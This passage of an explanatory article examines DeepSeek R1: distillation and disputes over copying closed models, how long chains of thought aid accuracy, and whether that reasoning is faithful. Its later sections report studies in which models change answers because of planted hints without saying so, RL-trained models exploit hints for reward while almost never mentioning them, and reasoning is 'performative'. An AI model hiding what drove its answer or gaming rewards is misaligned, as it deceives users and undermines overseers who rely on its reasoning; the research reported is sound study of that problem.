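Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, found that a much smaller set could work if they chose it carefully. They selected 1,000 questions from 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, and trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on a Google model's answers to them. It solved 50% of the AIME 2024 problems, and 56.7% when they made it reason for longer. DeepSeek reached 72.6% with 800,000 examples, although it also used a different teacher model. A small set seems to be enough to get a capable model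 to reason at length, but more data still helps.

DeepSeek extended the idea of an interim specialist with DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025. It used RL to train separate specialists in areas such as maths, programming and search, then trained the final model on data the specialists produced.

Newer methods also address a weakness of plain SFT. During training, the student continues the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own, including any mistakes. *Distillation without the dark*, from the AI model-hosting company Baseten, describes a replication of a Microsoft Research method in which the student learns from its own answers. A reward model scores those answers and keeps adapting as the student improves. Baseten used the method to train a 4-billion-weight Qwen model with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the teacher.

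### The dispute over closed models

Since distillation needs only a teacher's text, developers can also attempt it with closed models. R1's licence permits distillation. The leading American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, forbid customers in their terms of service to use model outputs to train competitors, and they accuse Chinese developers of doing so anyway. Toner (2026) summarized the allegations in testimony to the US Senate. The most detailed came from Anthropic, which said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions that it judged to be distillation attempts. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of using disguised methods to copy American models, in a memo to Congress reported in The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

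In September 2026 OpenAI alleged that people associated with Moonshot were behind parts of a large distillation campaign, but it offered no hard evidence for the link, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). A month later The Information, citing people with direct knowledge, reported that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to a Reuters summary in Deccan Chronicle, *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026). These claims concern much later models and are not evidence about how DeepSeek trained R1.

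*The distillation panic*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, takes a calmer view, describing distillation as a standard technique and the use of closed models for it as a long-standing grey area. Nvidia trained its latest Nemotron models largely on the outputs of Chinese open-weight models, and Ai2 trained its Olmo models, which Lambert helps to build, on the outputs of both open and closed ones. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers now also build products on Chinese open models. These examples show how common the technique is, but they don't settle whether the disputed uses were legitimate, because using an open model under its licence is different from breaking a contract.

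The companies also object on safety grounds. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an industry brief, warns that a copy may gain the original's abilities without its safety measures. OpenAI makes a related argument about reasoning text. According to O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026), student models in OpenAI's experiments on coding and defensive security did better when they learned from exact chains of thought than from summaries. The result fits DeepSeek's experience that long, complete examples make good training data, and it gives companies a reason to hide their models' full chains of thought.

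O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning because paying customers need it to notice when an automated process is going wrong. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) proposes leaving the reasoning visible but changing how the teacher picks its tokens, so that students trained on the text learn poorly. On two sets of maths problems, these students did much worse than students trained on ordinary output from an equally accurate teacher.

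## What the long chain of thought does and whether it explains the answer

Alammar says R1 is good at maths and reasoning because it can spend more time on a problem by writing thinking tokens that "explain its chain of thought". There is much stronger evidence that these tokens help the model reach better answers than that they show a reader how it reached them.

### How writing helps

To produce a token, R1 runs its input through its 61 blocks once. This limits how many steps of calculation can go into any single token, however hard the question is. But each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so it draws every token from a distribution of this form:

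P(next token | question, all tokens written so far)

A model that has to answer 47 × 36 immediately must do the whole multiplication within a few tokens, but if it first writes 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282, it only has to add two numbers that are already in its input. The text stores intermediate results and also lets the model correct them. If the model writes 272 instead of 282, it can redo the multiplication on a later line and use the corrected figure after that, though the mistake stays in the input and may still affect later tokens.

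Test-time computation is the computation a model uses while answering. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek measured its effect on 366 problems from 2024 maths competitions. R1 solved 61.8% of them with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average output of 711 tokens. R1 used more tokens on harder problems, from fewer than 7,000 on the simple ones to more than 18,000 on the most difficult. It used fewer than 100 for a question like 1 + 1.

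Majority voting over 16 answers hardly raised GPT-4o's score, even though 16 answers of 711 tokens add up to about 11,400 tokens, more than R1's average. On AIME 2024, voting over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with single answers. DeepSeek's explanation is that separate answers cannot build on one another, whereas each line of a chain of thought can use the lines before it. Voting also works only if the right answer comes up more often than any wrong one. It did raise R1's AIME score, to 86.7%, because some of R1's chains get stuck on a wrong path that a fresh attempt avoids.

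R1 and GPT-4o differ in their training as well as in how much they write, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap comes from the extra tokens. Interrupting a single model is a better test. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of the May 2025 version of R1 at various points and made it choose an answer. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, its early choices matched its final answer only slightly more often than chance, and the match improved gradually as it reasoned further. On MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test that mostly requires recall, its choices matched its final answer well from the beginning. The long text therefore contributes much more on hard questions than on easy ones.

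A longer chain of thought is not always better, even on hard questions. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found that each maths problem had a "sweet spot", a range of lengths within which R1 was most accurate. Chains longer than that were substantially less accurate. Some may have been long because the model had already gone wrong, so the extra text did not necessarily cause the errors. But the paper also found that cutting R1 off at a fixed number of tokens could greatly reduce costs with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that much of the text was unnecessary. Asking R1 in the prompt to keep to a token budget did not work well.

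### Longer answers and the "aha moment"

R1-Zero's answers grew longer during RL without any instruction to write at length, and DeepSeek took this as a sign that the model was developing better ways to reason. Three people at DeepSeek listed ten words associated with reflection, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". By the end of training, their count was five to seven times what it had been at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

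The best-known example comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero working on an equation with nested square roots. After squaring both sides twice, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the start. DeepSeek says the passage demonstrates the "power and beauty" of reinforcement learning. The printed excerpt is less impressive than that description, because the model repeats its first step and the text breaks off before any new idea or answer.

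In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked whether this behaviour was new by running R1-Zero's base model, V3-Base, on 500 maths questions. They looked for reflection with both a keyword list and a language-model judge, and found a fair amount of it in V3-Base's answers. In one answer about Pascal's triangle, V3-Base wrote "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking" and tried again. R1-Zero reflected more often, so RL seems to have strengthened behaviour that the base model had learned from its training text.

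The word counts are also hard to interpret without the length of the answers. Liu and colleagues found that correct answers grew from an average of 621 characters in V3-Base to 4,965 in R1-Zero, and incorrect ones from 1,039 to 8,206, an eightfold increase in both cases. If DeepSeek counted words per answer, longer answers alone would account for a five- to sevenfold rise. The spikes in "wait" may also have a simple cause. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The jump in accuracy supports Alammar's claim that room to think helps, but the late change in R1-Zero's behaviour coincided with this change in the settings.

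Reflection didn't reliably improve answers either. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the answers with and without reflection. For nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. This comparison probably understates the value of reflection, since a model is more likely to reconsider an attempt that is going badly.

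They also found a possible cause of growing length in the RL algorithm. As originally published, GRPO averages the training signal over the tokens of each answer. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, but one has 1,000 tokens and the other 10,000. The signal is −0.00058 per token for the short answer and only −0.000058 for the long one, so training discourages long wrong answers less strongly than short ones. Among correct answers, short ones get the stronger encouragement. When the researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights using ordinary GRPO, its answers kept getting longer even after its rewards were rising more slowly. With their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, wrong answers were much shorter and accuracy was about the same.

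It is unclear how much this affected R1-Zero. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by answer length, but the training code may have differed from the formula. Liu and colleagues' length figures show little sign of the bias, because wrong answers were about 1.7 times as long as correct ones both before and after RL. This is only a rough check, since the questions that R1-Zero still got wrong were probably harder. DeepSeek does accept that the choice of algorithm can affect length, and notes that the per-token penalty in the usual PPO setup may limit how long answers grow. Growth in length is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning unless accuracy also rises, as it did for R1-Zero.

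### Whether the text explains the answer

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. R1's training did little to ensure faithfulness, because reasoning could earn the same accuracy reward whether or not it mentioned a decisive influence on the answer.

The style of the text can also mislead readers. R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or avoided pronouns, while R1 often writes "I". DeepSeek introduced this through its starter examples because users find first-person reasoning more intuitive and engaging. For the chains of thought in its general examples, it also asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone and an opening that considers what the user really needs. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that such patterns may lead to "unwarranted trust" and says they mainly reflect DeepSeek's engineering. An opening like "Okay, let me think about this" is part of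 the product's design and gives no information about how R1 arrived at its answer.

One way to test faithfulness is to plant a hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the options, using six types of hint. When a model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. The measure is:

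faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that R1 acknowledged the hint 39% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it, so length doesn't guarantee disclosure. Chen and colleagues also used RL to train models to exploit hints for reward, and the models then mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

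These figures are low, but *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention the cues that influence them significantly more often than non-reasoning models do. The paper suggests that rule-based rewards may encourage this. One possible reason is that a program checking the final answer gives no credit for reasoning that merely looks good.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. When a hint changed R1's answer, R1 acknowledged the hint 74.8% of the time. This doesn't show that R1 became more faithful, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judging differed and the hosted model may have changed. On the same answers, a second judging method, which searched for key phrases and then passed unclear cases to three language models, gave a rate of 94.8%. By either method,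 R1 sometimes changed its answer because of a hint but gave other reasons.

The type of hint also mattered. The table gives the rates for all 12 models together. It omits the sixth type, which put the target option first in the list and rarely changed an answer.

| What the prompt said about the hinted option | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
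| A Stanford professor believed it was correct | 53.9% |
| A data tag listed it as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected it | 77.7% |
| It came from unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The models' chains of thought were most likely to mention hints that suggested cheating and least likely to mention social pressure. This is unfortunate for ordinary users, who are far more likely to cite an expert's opinion or an earlier answer from the model than to supply a stolen answer key.

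Hint tests rely on the text alone, but Boppana and colleagues also looked inside the network. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts which option the model will finally choose from the network's internal activity partway through the reasoning. They compared it with another language model that had only the text up to that point. On the general knowledge questions, the probe could usually predict the answer long before the text revealed it. In 215 of 522 cases, its confidence was at least 90% at every step.

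One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted the answer with over 90% confidence before R1 had written anything, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. The researchers call this text performative because it reads like deliberation although the answer is already fixed. On the graduate-level science questions, the probe and the text-only model improved at nearly the same rate, which suggests that R1 was using the written reasoning to reach its answers.

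Changes of direction in the text were more informative than its general tone. When the probe was confident throughout an answer, backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realizations were about half as common per step as in other answers. In a question about Python, the probe's prediction changed at about the point where R1 noted a difference between Python 2 and 3. But across questions, the researchers found that the text sometimes changed before the internal prediction and sometimes after, so a "wait" is a reasonable sign of uncertainty somewhere in the answer but doesn't show exactly when the model changed course.

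### Reading a chain of thought in practice

A very long response to an easy question often signals a problem. DeepSeek admits that R1 overthinks simple questions, and most of that text is unnecessary. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as their probe was 95% confident, it used 68% fewer tokens on general knowledge questions and kept 97% of its accuracy. Someone without access to the network's internals can't use such a probe, but can give less weight to a long deliberation over a fact that the model either has or lacks.

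Repetition is more worrying on a hard problem. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 tends to "ruminate", returning to ways of setting up the problem that it has already tried instead of exploring others. Its repeated checks often lacked variety too, so three confirmations in a row may be the same check repeated. When the text became very long, R1 sometimes lost coherence altogether. Starting again is usually better than letting such a chain continue. On AIME 2024, at least one of 64 attempts succeeded on 90.0% of the problems, about ten points above R1's score for single answers.

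A reader should also check that the answer follows from the reasoning. If the working for 47 × 36 ends in 1,692 and the reply gives 1,962, the mistake is easy to find. It is harder to notice reasoning that leads towards one option and then switches, with weak justification, to the one the user suggested. A simple version of the hint test is to ask the question again in a new conversation without the suggestion.

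Such influences are harder to detect from the final reply alone. In a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in 95.5% of R1's chains of thought and 72.5% of its replies. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%.

By early 2026, models that reason at length were common enough for Young to choose 12 open-weight ones from nine developers, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion weights. They vary too much for R1 to represent them all. The typical chain of thought in Young's test ranged from 827 tokens for MiniMax-M2.5 to 3,818 for Ai2's OLMo-3-7B-Think. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and neither a model's size nor the length of its reasoning predicted it well.
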